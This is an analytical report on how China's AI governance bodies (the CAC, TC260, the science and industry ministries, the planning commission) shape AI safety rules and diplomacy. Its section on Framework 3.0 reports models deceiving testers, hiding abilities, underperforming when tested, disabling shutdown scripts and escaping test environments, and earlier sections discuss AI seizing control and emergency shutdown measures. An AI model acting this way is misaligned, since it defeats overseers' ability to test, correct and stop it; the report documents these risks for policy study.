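The CAC is both a state regulator and the office of the party's cyberspace commission, which Xi chaired before Cai Qi took over. Zhuang Rongwen has led the agency since 2018. Asia Society's analysts conclude that his three posts, including one in the propaganda department, tie AI regulation directly to the party's control of information.

They also expect the CAC's assessments of AI threats to reach the top leadership quickly, because Cai sits above the cyberspace system. This is an inference from the organisational chart, since such assessments are secret. If it is right, the CAC can tell Xi's closest aide that a particular model is dangerous and propose a rule to deal with it, which the Foreign Ministry would find difficult.

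The party connection also affects what the agency's officials are likely to consider dangerous. An official who answers to the propaganda system has good reason to worry about an otherwise harmless chatbot if it criticises the party.

### Content security and model testing

The CAC uses the term "content security" for keeping what AI systems produce or recommend within political limits. According to Sheehan, this was the agency's main concern for most of the past five years. Its rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI were meant mainly to stop the new technology from disrupting existing controls on online content.

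Chatbots made those controls harder to apply. A censor can read an article and delete it, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so the regulator has to judge in advance how it is likely to respond. The CAC therefore requires registration and testing before release, and technical standards specify how to run the tests. Developers of large language models must complete a security assessment, and Asia Society's analysts describe filing with the CAC as the main way to get a generative AI service cleared. The CAC also works with technical bodies, including CNCERT, the national centre that coordinates responses to cyberattacks and other computer emergencies.

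The registration system gives the CAC experience in making companies test their models, which is why some foreign analysts see the agency as a useful partner. But because of the system's origins, registration proves only that a model has met the regulator's requirements, especially on content. Foreigners cannot conclude from it that anyone has checked whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

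Sheehan says that in roughly the last two years the CAC and the bodies under it have begun to address other risks, including psychological harm, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the practical dangers of AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. The three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework are the best public record of this change.

### The first Framework

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. The official English text lists 26 risks and matches them with technical and policy responses. This guidance does not bind companies.

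Half of the risks are inherent in the technology, including reasoning that nobody can explain, biased or invented output, poisoned training data, and stolen or altered models. TC260, a technical committee, includes one geopolitical risk among these engineering problems, warning that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to maliciously disrupt the AI supply chain. Chinese diplomats make the same complaint at the UN.

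The other half come from how people use AI. TC260 says that AI-generated content can threaten "ideological security" and that states can use AI for "cognitive warfare", which includes spreading false news and interfering in other countries' social order. The same list also covers automated cyberattacks and the possibility that AI could help people without specialist training design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. At the end, under ethical risks, TC260 adds that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

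TC260 proposes only limited responses to these extreme risks. For weapons, it recommends keeping sensitive material out of training data and tracing how customers use AI systems. For a loss of human control, the technical response it lists is to have effective emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. It also suggests registering systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, but gives no figure.

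### What version 2.0 changed

TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, and CNCERT had a larger part in it than in the first version. According to the CAC's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, CNCERT brought together research institutes, specialist AI bodies and companies to write it under the CAC's guidance, and it became a TC260 technical document. Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the acknowledgments include universities and leading laboratories as well as Alibaba and Huawei. The text is therefore stronger evidence of what a wide group of Chinese experts could agree on, with the regulator's approval, than of what the CAC's own officials worry about most.

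The new version adds a third class of risk, called derivative risks, which covers the wider effects of AI on society. These include falling demand for labour, pressure on electricity and water supplies, emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots, and damage to people's ability to learn and create. The new version also gives more attention to open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. It warns that criminals could use such models to train malicious ones, and that flaws in a base model could spread to everything built on it. TC260 had already mentioned the spread of flaws in 2024. The new version proposes better assessment of how they spread, but Sheehan and Singer find this remedy unsatisfying.

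The framework now includes an explanation of how AI adds to the danger from weapons. Developers train models on huge collections of text that may contain basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and some systems can also search for more. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the framework's warning that extremists could use these capabilities to acquire such knowledge and even make weapons.

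They also added a principle of preventing loss of control and an appendix on trustworthy AI, which calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and for developers to install "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes and says it brought existential risk into policy considerations.

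Hong is right about the emphasis, but the idea was not new. The passage on AI seeking power and competing with humanity for control is very similar in both versions, and so is the advice to exclude weapons material from training data. Version 2.0 gives these risks more prominence and proposes more ways to deal with them.

The other major addition is a method for grading risk. In 2024, TC260 had called for different rules for different types of AI without explaining how to classify them. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes three factors: where people use the system, how capable it is, and how many people or operations depend on it. The five risk levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A chatbot that recommends films to a few hundred people would presumably rank low, but the same model might rank much higher if it helped run a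 power grid.

The method leaves most of the hard decisions to the regulators of individual sectors, who are asked to adapt it. Sheehan and Singer call it high-level and somewhat bureaucratic. A hospital regulator and a transport regulator could apply the same five labels quite differently.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2024) | Version 2.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main author | TC260 | CNCERT, for TC260 |
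| Classes of risk | Inherent and application | Inherent, application and derivative |
| Weapons | Listed as misuse of dual-use technology | Explains how models acquire and pass on the knowledge |
| Loss of human control | Last item, under ethical risks | Also a governing principle, with emergency shutdown measures |
| Grading | Recommended, with no method | Three factors and five levels |
| Safety advice | Arranged by type of developer or user | Arranged by stage, from research to use |

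### From guidance to standards

The Framework matters partly because TC260 can turn its suggestions into technical standards. In January 2025, four months after the first version, the committee released a draft plan for the standards needed to implement the Framework. The standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by autumn 2025, according to Sheehan and Singer. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risk.

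In March 2026 the committee created a working group on AI, WG9. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a leading research institute. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports that 89 organisations had joined by its first meeting in Zhuhai, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. The members discussed five standards under development and eight new proposals. A second meeting, in Shanghai in May, drew more than 350 people and covered 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

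Two of the group's projects would create mandatory standards for companies. One covers AI companions and other services that imitate human relationships. It accompanies a regulation that the CAC published in draft in December 2025 and that became final in April 2026. The drafters are arguing about how to protect children, prevent users from becoming too dependent and let people delete a companion's memories of them. The group's leaders expect approval in April 2027.

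The CAC itself proposed the other mandatory standard, on AI agents, and the state-owned operator China Mobile is leading the drafting. The standard would require human intervention in high-risk operations, continuous monitoring and a means of emergency shutdown. These measures turn the Framework's language on human control into practical requirements for software on phones and computers. Some participants object that the technology is immature, that nobody has clearly defined an "intelligent agent" and that binding rules could hold back innovation.

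A separate TC260 group is working on how agents handle data and on AI users' privacy. None of the four projects that SESEC describes in detail deals mainly with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, though TC260 may address these in other standards. The clearest progress towards binding requirements so far concerns products that many Chinese people use, which the CAC already had authority over.

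### Version 3.0

On 14 September 2026, TC260 released version 3.0 at the opening of that year's cybersecurity week in Jinan. The official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technical support centre first among the contributors and does not mention CNCERT. The CAC may have brought the work closer to its headquarters, or CNCERT may equally have remained involved as one of the unnamed institutions.

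TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats as current problems some dangers that the first version had placed in the future. It lists flaws of today's models that include taking permissions and resources without authorisation, deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing users' instructions. It refers to reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and entered real computer systems. The preface says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself and raises the question of whether its development could outrun human prediction and control.

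The document now has a separate section on cyberattacks. It describes AI that lets unskilled attackers give orders in ordinary language, defences that cannot keep up, and agents that decide to attack a system while pursuing a legitimate task. The document also includes an appendix on managing the risks of agents and a commitment to study common rules for catastrophic AI risks.

The document still describes innovation as the first priority and lists illegal output and foreign export controls among the risks. Like its predecessors, it is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products.

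The three versions show that the CAC's published agenda has widened, but they are poor evidence of its priorities, because a list of this kind can include nearly every risk without choosing between them. Regulations require such choices. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that control over political content had driven China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs playing a smaller part, and they did not expect this to change. The rules on AI companions suggest that psychological harm has since become a more serious regulatory concern. Comparable rules on weapons or self-improving AI would be stronger evidence than a list that the agency gives those dangers similar weight.

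### One word for safety and security

Some of the disagreement among foreign observers about the CAC comes from translation. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers who work on AI usually use "safety" for harm that an AI system might cause, including by escaping human control, and "security" for protection against attackers or threats to a state.

The cover of version 3.0 translates *anquan* as "safety" in the title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Foreign organisations have also used both translations for WG9. Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026) describes it as a group on AI safety, while Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* describes it as a group on AI security. SESEC used "AI Safety" in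 the heading of its written report on the Zhuhai meeting and "AI Security" in that of the web version, *TC260 Standards Week 2026*.

These choices can mislead readers. In the official English text of version 1.0, "content safety" includes protecting the party's ideology, so a reader who sees a Chinese requirement for "AI safety" testing may expect tests for dangerous capabilities when most of the questions are about politics. A reader who sees "AI security" may assume a document is only about censorship or hacking and miss its passages on AI that deceives its testers.

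Chinese experts can distinguish these risks, as the Framework's detailed lists show. But the shared word makes it natural for one agency to handle all of them, and it lets officials describe censorship and preventing catastrophes as parts of the same task. It may also make diplomacy easier at first, since two governments can agree to discuss "AI safety" before discovering they mean different things.

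The phrase "loss of control" has a similar problem. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. The paper starts from the ordinary meaning, in which something no longer works according to set rules or human wishes, or people can no longer manage it. That could describe an AI system that resists shutdown or one that merely breaks content rules. Sheehan and Singer add a political meaning, writing that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control. If party officials see it that way, they have a reason to take the risk seriously whether or not they agree with Western researchers about AI.

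### How the agency acts abroad

The CAC's main international event is the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. In July 2022 the conference became an international organisation headquartered in Beijing. CNCERT was one of its founders, along with Alibaba, Tencent, two other Chinese institutions and GSMA, the global association of mobile phone operators. The CAC can use the organisation to bring foreign companies and experts together without having to negotiate with their governments.

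AI now takes up much of the World Internet Conference's work. Its AI committee runs a programme of discussions on standards for responsible AI, which an official described in May as a way to build professional consensus (World Internet Conference, 2026). In March the conference announced a series of annual reports on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and planned to present the first findings at its 2026 summit in Wuzhen. An earlier conference report proposed a global system for AI safety centred on the UN. On that point the CAC's forum supports the Foreign Ministry's position.

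The Framework also has foreign readers. All three versions include an English translation. China Daily reported that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, highlighted version 2.0 for its guidance on classifying risks. Such attention makes the CAC known for more than censorship.

Still, Sheehan and Singer think version 2.0 was mainly for a Chinese audience. The CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the UN meetings where China presented a different initiative on spreading AI through the economy. The first version had also led quickly to Chinese standards. They think China wants to lead by example with the Framework rather than use it to prepare a particular international agreement. The timing of version 3.0 fits this interpretation, although Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited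 that version to foreign journalists the day after its release.

The newsletter Geopolitechs went further in 2025, predicting that the CAC would concentrate on domestic regulation and let the planned World AI Cooperation Organization represent China abroad. Version 3.0 of the Framework does name that organisation as a platform for international cooperation. Geopolitechs also suggested that annual updates of the Framework help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy without issuing many new binding rules. If so, foreign recognition may be most useful to the CAC at home, as evidence for the leadership that its approach has standing abroad.

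Standards give the CAC a less visible way to gain influence abroad. At the Zhuhai meeting, TC260 set up a study group to compare Chinese and international cybersecurity standards and to help China propose international ones. WG9 was also planning to translate two standards into foreign languages. Foreign companies that sell in China have to pay attention to these standards whatever their governments think of the CAC, and those that belong to WG9 can comment on the drafts.

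### Partner or censor?

Sheehan considers the CAC and the bodies under it the best Chinese counterpart for talks about compulsory testing of advanced models. They have run a national registration and testing system for several years, their experts wrote the Framework, and the CAC can reach Cai Qi through few intermediaries. An understanding about how to test models for hacking ability, for example, would be worth more if the Chinese participants could later write the test into a standard and require companies to use it.

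But Sheehan also describes the CAC as party-centred, preoccupied with ideology and largely domestic. It often dealt with American technology companies in the early 2010s, when they still hoped to enter the Chinese market, but as far as he knows, it has little experience discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials. He could see it leading a working group on testing, though probably not a whole delegation.

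Asia Society's analysts raise a different doubt, arguing that no Chinese body has both the technical skill and the clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The CAC has authority over content, algorithms and data, but much of the relevant expertise is in institutes such as Zhou's laboratory in Shanghai. Chinese testers also seem to work less closely with AI companies than the US government's testing centre does with American ones. A CAC official might therefore be able to promise that companies will run a test, but not be able to judge whether the test is good.

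Zhou's appointment to chair WG9 partly answers this objection. His laboratory published its own framework for managing frontier AI risks in July 2025 with Concordia AI, which connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers. The working group therefore gives the CAC access to people who know the science and are used to working with foreigners, but it doesn't give them power over the agency's decisions. A standards committee that includes foreign companies is also an unlikely place to discuss secret tests of cyberattack capabilities.

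The CAC makes most sense as a partner for foreign governments that want to compare testing methods for risks both sides already list, such as automated hacking or help with biological weapons. It is less suited to broader talks on AI, where its officials would have to speak for ministries they do not control. Foreign governments would also need to specify which tests they mean, since cooperating on *anquan* in general could mean helping to improve a system of political censorship.

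## What part does the science ministry play?

The science ministry led China's first attempts to write ethical principles for AI, and Chinese diplomats still use some of the phrases its experts chose. The industry ministry has since taken over the lead on AI ethics, though a science vice minister still represents China at international AI meetings. The science ministry now mainly plans research and advises the party leadership. Little of that advice is public, so any influence the ministry has gained as an adviser is much harder to see than the regulatory work it has lost.

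### The 2017 plan and the early ethics texts

The State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Sheehan thinks the science ministry was probably the plan's lead author, and says it definitely led the implementation. Prominent Chinese figures cite the plan as proof that China thought about risk early. Fu Ying, for example, said in Paris that it had called for safe, controllable and sustainable AI (Tsinghua CISS, *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理*, 2025).

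A national expert committee on AI governance published a set of governance principles and then, in September 2021, more detailed ethical norms. The committee's chair is Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar whose institute also advises the Foreign Ministry, according to Asia Society. The science ministry's notice of the norms, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), lists six basic requirements: improve human well-being, promote fairness, protect privacy, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, take responsibility, and learn about ethics. Another 18 requirements apply to people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The norms are guidance and do not bind companies.

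Some of this wording reappeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative two years later. The committee had called for a "people-centred" approach (以人为本) and for "improving human well-being" (增进人类福祉). The Initiative repeats the first phrase and adds only the word "common" to the second. The demand that AI always remain under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下) has the same Chinese wording in the 2021 norms and the 2023 Initiative. The Chinese government (2025) submitted the Initiative's text to a UN commission on science and technology in November 2025.

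Sheehan also believes that the committee's texts influenced the Initiative. The phrase "people-centred" is weak evidence, because the party used it long before it had an AI policy. The sentence on human control is more distinctive. The Initiative's drafters may have copied it from the norms, or experts such as Xue may have suggested it to both groups. In either case, the science ministry need not have helped write the Initiative.

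Other agencies now use similar language. In May 2026, the CAC's committee TC260 released guidelines on AI ethics and safety that emphasise human-centred development and human leadership over AI systems (World Internet Conference, 2026).

### The 2023 reorganisation

Since the party revived the Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023, the science minister, Yin Hejun, has also directed the commission's office. Sheehan describes the change as a promotion for science policy, which had belonged to a State Council ministry and now came under a party commission.

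The ministry gave up some lesser responsibilities, including agricultural science. It kept three main tasks: advising on strategy, planning how to overcome China's dependence on "chokepoint" technologies that foreign governments can withhold, and reforming the research system. People in China told Sheehan that the ministry was now supposed to be "the OSTP of China", a reference to the White House office that advises the American president on science. He is unsure how close the parallel is, partly because the ministry is more directly involved in allocating research money.

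Asia Society's analysts describe the commission as a strategic coordinator. It picks out promising local policy experiments and spreads them through the science ministry and the party's provincial science committees. It also helps coordinate large state programmes in AI, semiconductors and data infrastructure.

The reorganisation therefore narrowed the ministry's work but gave it more direct access to the top leadership. According to Sheehan, the ministry has been less involved in domestic AI regulation since then. If agencies still compete mainly by persuading senior leaders, as Halpern found in the 1980s, the ministry may have benefited overall.

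### How AI ethics review moved to the industry ministry

Ethics review is a check an organisation carries out before it begins research that could harm people or society. China's leadership began to extend this practice beyond medicine around 2019, first with a plan for a national ethics committee and later with policy guidelines and a revised science law. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun found these documents too general to apply in practice (*企业或需自设伦理委员会*, 2023).

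The science ministry filled this gap with measures on ethics reviews, which it published in draft in April 2023. It released the final version that October with nine other bodies, including the science and technology commission of the armed forces. Organisations doing sensitive research had to set up ethics committees. The measures covered human gene editing, brain implants and AI models that could manipulate public opinion, according to the summary in *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The science ministry came first among the issuing bodies, and the official notice records the approval of the new Central Science and Technology Commission. The reorganisation thus did not immediately end the ministry's role in regulating AI, which the commission supported for a time.

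In August 2025 the industry ministry posted a draft of separate AI rules. Ten agencies adopted the final version on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government departments* (2026), although Sheehan dates it to 2025. The industry ministry announced the final version on 3 April 2026 (Xinhua, *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance*, 2026).

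The industry ministry is listed first and the science ministry fourth in both the draft, which appears in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), and the final version. Places below the first are hard to interpret. The CAC, for example, fell from second to eighth, though the rules on its registration system hardly changed.

The articles of the rules are better evidence of who is in charge. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), the science ministry coordinates the supervision of science ethics as a whole, while the industry ministry governs AI ethics with other departments. The two ministries jointly decide which AI projects are risky enough to need a second review. The industry ministry also interprets the rules with other departments, so companies unsure what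 the rules mean have reason to ask it first.

A developer whose project may raise ethical risks applies to its organisation's ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if the organisation has no suitable committee. At least five members normally meet to consider the application, and the committee has 30 days to approve it, reject it or ask for changes. Three kinds of project then go to a panel of outside experts:

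- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk

The expert panel has another 30 days. A company may skip this second review if it has already gone through a registration process that covers ethics, such as the CAC's for generative AI. The industry ministry therefore gained authority over AI ethics without taking over the CAC's system.

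These rules keep much of the science ministry's earlier work. Five of the six subjects that reviewers must consider were also among the six requirements of 2021: human well-being, fairness, control and trustworthiness, accountability, and privacy. The sixth is now transparency. The ministry's 2023 list already included highly autonomous decision-making systems and models that influence public opinion.

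The science ministry may have lost a contest over AI ethics, or the government may have given a specialised subject to a more suitable agency. In *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), the industry and technology expert Wei Yiming calls the rules an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing science ethics system. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) similarly describes a division of labour in which the science ministry coordinates while the industry ministry and others implement.

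Such a division makes practical sense because AI ethics now includes commercial questions, such as whether a delivery company's algorithm exploits its drivers, and the industry ministry deals more with companies. In May 2026 the industry ministry launched a pilot programme in provinces that already have national zones for industrial AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The documents show that responsibility moved but not whether the two ministries fought over it, and no public account describes the science ministry objecting to the change.

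### Who represented China at the AI summits

Governments have held a series of international AI summits since 2023, starting at Bletchley Park in Britain. China sent a vice minister from the science ministry to two of the first four.

| Summit | China's representative | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, science vice minister | Late invitation, to the ministerial meeting only |
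| Seoul, May 2024 | Unclear | Invitation to the ministerial meeting only |
| Paris, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Early invitation at leader level |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Chen Jiachang, science vice minister | Recovering relations with India; Chinese New Year |

China played a small part in the AI Seoul Summit. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the governments at the ministers' sessions. But China is not among the 27 countries whose ministers endorsed the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

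Sources disagree about who represented China at the Paris summit. Asia Society's briefing says it was a science vice minister but gives no source. The Foreign Ministry's announcement, *President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (2025), names Zhang Guoqing. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) reports Zhang's speech and his meeting with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Sheehan also names Zhang, and Geopolitechs identifies him as head of the delegation. A science vice minister may have travelled with him, but Zhang was clearly China's chief representative.

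The change from Wu to Zhang could reflect the summits' different subjects. Bletchley Park was about the safety of advanced models, and Wu is a former AI scientist. Several Chinese participants in Paris felt that the emphasis had moved from safety to development and innovation, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025). Zhang's portfolio was industry, and during his domestic inspection tours he had repeatedly urged manufacturers to use AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025).

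The summit's subject does not explain whom China sent to New Delhi. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports that more than 85 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration there about economic growth and sharing the benefits of AI. Those subjects would suggest an official responsible for industry or the economy, but China sent a science vice minister.

The level at which China was invited explains more. *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the hosts at both Bletchley Park and Seoul invited China only to the ministers' meeting. Sheehan adds that Chinese leaders thought the British invitation had come at the last minute, while France invited them early and at leader level. During a visit to France in May 2024, Xi had also signalled that China was willing to attend, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson presented Zhang's trip as carrying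 out what Xi and Macron had agreed. Sending a vice minister would have looked like a snub. Once the leadership had decided to send a vice premier, Zhang's responsibility for industry may have made him the obvious choice.

It is unclear at what level India invited China. Relations between the two countries were still recovering, and an Indian diplomat in Shanghai welcomed China's attendance as a sign of "growing positive momentum" (NDTV, *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy*, 2026). The state of relations and the summit's overlap with Chinese New Year may both help explain why China sent a less senior official than it had to Paris.

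Agency standing is the weakest of the three explanations. If the science ministry had lost its place in summit diplomacy by 2025, China would have had little reason to choose it again a year later. China may usually choose it when foreign science ministries organise a meeting. South Korea's and Britain's science ministries, for example, jointly hosted the ministers' session in Seoul.

But representing China does not mean deciding its position. In New Delhi, Chen presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and promised to help implement China's UN resolution on AI for developing countries, according to Tsinghua's I-AIIG (2026). A Foreign Ministry official could have given much the same speech, and officials from that ministry also attended.

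### Has the ministry faded?

Sheehan now calls the science ministry's role in domestic AI regulation largely indirect, but the ministry remained active abroad in 2026. On 5 May, Chen spoke at UN headquarters to the Group of Friends, the coalition that China and Zambia lead. He talked about open-source AI and building an international innovation ecosystem (Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation in AI* (2026)). These subjects are close to the ministry's work on research cooperation, but China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, co-chaired the meeting.

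The science ministry was much less visible in July, when China released the International AI Ethics Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference. The plan asks countries to consider ethics throughout an AI system's life, match precautions to the level of risk and update their rules as the technology changes. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the plan came out "under the joint guidance" of the industry ministry and "relevant parties". The industry ministry will work with international organisations to carry it out.

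The report does not name a formal issuing body, and the science ministry may be one of the unnamed parties, but only the industry ministry has publicly taken responsibility for the plan. On the same day, the planning commission and other departments issued a separate plan for international AI cooperation that also covers ethics (Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026)). Other agencies were therefore leading both of China's new proposals on AI ethics for foreign governments, five years after the science ministry published its expert committee's norms.

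The ministry therefore plays a smaller role in regulating AI and writing ethics texts, but it still represents China in AI diplomacy. Its interests in that diplomacy are harder to establish. Summits give its officials access to foreign scientists and research agencies, and in New Delhi Chen also discussed scientific cooperation with other delegations. What he learned there could help his ministry when it advises the leadership on how quickly AI is advancing and which research to fund.

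## What do the industry ministry and the planning commission want?

The industry ministry (MIIT), which now leads on AI ethics review, spends most of its effort promoting the companies it regulates. It wants them to build AI, find uses for it and sell it. The planning commission (NDRC) wants AI to spread through the whole economy, and it runs programmes that other ministries and the provinces have to carry out. Both therefore have reason to favour diplomacy that opens foreign markets and puts Chinese technical methods into international standards. This preference is inferred from their duties, plans and projects, as it is for the CAC.

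### The industry ministry's institutes

The industry ministry's institutes do technical work for the CAC's regulations, and they also test and certify products. Sheehan thinks American officials should talk to the ministry about practical uses of AI and the industry standards those uses need.

The best known of these institutes is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which began in telecommunications research. Its staff advise the ministry, draft standards and evaluate companies' products. CAICT also runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a group of companies and research institutes formed in 2017. A company may therefore deal with CAICT when it comments on a draft standard, joins an alliance project and submits a model for testing. This gives CAICT's testers good access to companies, but also a reason to avoid embarrassing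 them.

Companies can benefit greatly from helping to write standards, because a company whose method becomes the standard avoids a redesign while its competitors have to adapt. A 2026 newsletter from the American National Standards Institute lists seven new Chinese guidance documents on how AI agents connect with one another. If one company's travel-booking agent has to pay through another company's payment agent, for example, both need a common way to identify themselves and pass on instructions.

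### Safety promises and safety tests

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the alliance's AI Safety Commitments, among them Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu. They promised to create safety teams and test their models, including by having testers try to make the models misbehave. They also promised to protect data and infrastructure, to be more open about what their models can do, and to support research on the risks of advanced AI.

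These promises resemble those that 16 companies, including Zhipu, made at the AI summit in Seoul that May. Those companies also agreed to define levels of risk at which they would not develop or release a model. The Chinese text has no equally clear stopping point, and the alliance has no legal power to punish companies that break their promises. Still, a signatory can show foreign customers a pledge much like those of its American competitors. Signing adds little work, since the CAC already requires companies to assess their chatbots before release.

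CAICT has backed the promises with some testing. In 2024 it launched a safety benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models. Many questions cover forbidden content, leaks of personal data and discrimination, but some test for signs that a model claims rights for itself or is hostile to humanity. In 2025 CAICT tested 15 Chinese open-source models by asking them for harmful code, such as code for fraud, and rated most of them a medium risk. It would have had little reason to publish that result if it only wanted to advertise Chinese industry.

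The coding test measures something that matters in practice, because a criminal could make the same requests. The questions about rights and hostility are weaker, since a model's answer is poor evidence of how it would behave with access to a computer system.

CAICT also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that China presents abroad as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Sheehan says several of its members, including CAICT, play significant roles in testing and policy, but he does not know whether the association adds to their power.

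### Standards at the United Nations

The industry ministry represents China at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Zhao Houlin, a Chinese engineer who had worked for one of the ministry's predecessors, led the ITU from 2015 to 2022. He was an international official as secretary-general, so his nationality does not prove that the ministry controlled the agency's work.

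Governments are the ITU's full members, but companies and research institutes can join its technical groups. A company may propose a subject for a standard. If the group accepts the proposal, engineers draft a text and members comment until they agree. The standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into its laws or purchasing rules.

In 2019 ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition. Critics complained that the drafts went beyond technical specifications and recommended ways of using the technology. Companies have a commercial reason to propose such standards. If a city government copies an ITU standard into its requirements for new cameras, a manufacturer whose cameras already meet it has an advantage over one that must change its design. AI has since become a larger part of the ITU's work, and in October 2024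 its members adopted their first resolution on AI standards.

### AI cooperation within BRICS

BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa and has since expanded. In August 2023 Xi announced that its members had agreed to form an AI study group within the BRICS Institute of Future Networks. CAICT runs the institute's Chinese branch. Industry ministry officials took part in the September 2024 expert meeting of the China-BRICS AI centre.

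*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) dates the centre to January 2025, so the experts may have met before it formally opened. The centre, in Shanghai's Xuhui district, is meant to help build AI infrastructure and train people. Basu expects China to use the World AI Cooperation Organization to bring such centres together.

Jiang Tianjiao and colleagues at Fudan University (2026), in *全球南方视角下的大金砖人工智能合作*, give three reasons for BRICS countries to cooperate on AI: to upgrade their industries, to increase their influence in the world, and to escape rich countries' technology restrictions and monopoly over the rules. The industry ministry has the most direct interest in upgrading industry. Chinese companies could meet partners through the centre and supply the data centres and software that other members need. But a study group, a centre and some meetings are modest results, and they do not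 show that any member has bought more Chinese AI.

### How the planning commission became a coordinator

Before 2023, the planning commission's main role in AI policy was building computing capacity. It ran "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a project to move computing work from the crowded east to western provinces with cheaper land and electricity.

According to Sheehan, the leadership widened the commission's role after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, apparently asking it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Chinese leaders were alarmed by how far ahead the United States was. They had spent 2020 to 2022 tightening control over technology companies, and now reconsidered how much to encourage them instead. Choosing the commission makes sense if they wanted to give economic growth more weight, since it plans the economy and has considerable power over funding.

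The signatures on regulations support this account. The planning commission did not sign the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 or on deepfakes in 2022. In July 2023, the CAC and six other agencies issued the rules on generative AI, and the planning commission was listed second among the signatories.

The planning commission's second place among the signatories is weaker evidence than it seems, because the commission would normally come right after the lead agency on any AI regulation it signed. Only the foreign and defence ministries precede it in the State Council's usual order of ministries. The more telling change is that it signed at all, though it did not do so consistently. It was not among the three agencies that joined the CAC in issuing rules on labelling AI-made content in March 2025.

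The AI+ programme is better evidence. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), addressed to every ministry and province, instructs the planning commission to "strengthen overall coordination". This gives the commission a public mandate to press other agencies on AI adoption, but not to coordinate their work on content rules, military AI or diplomacy.

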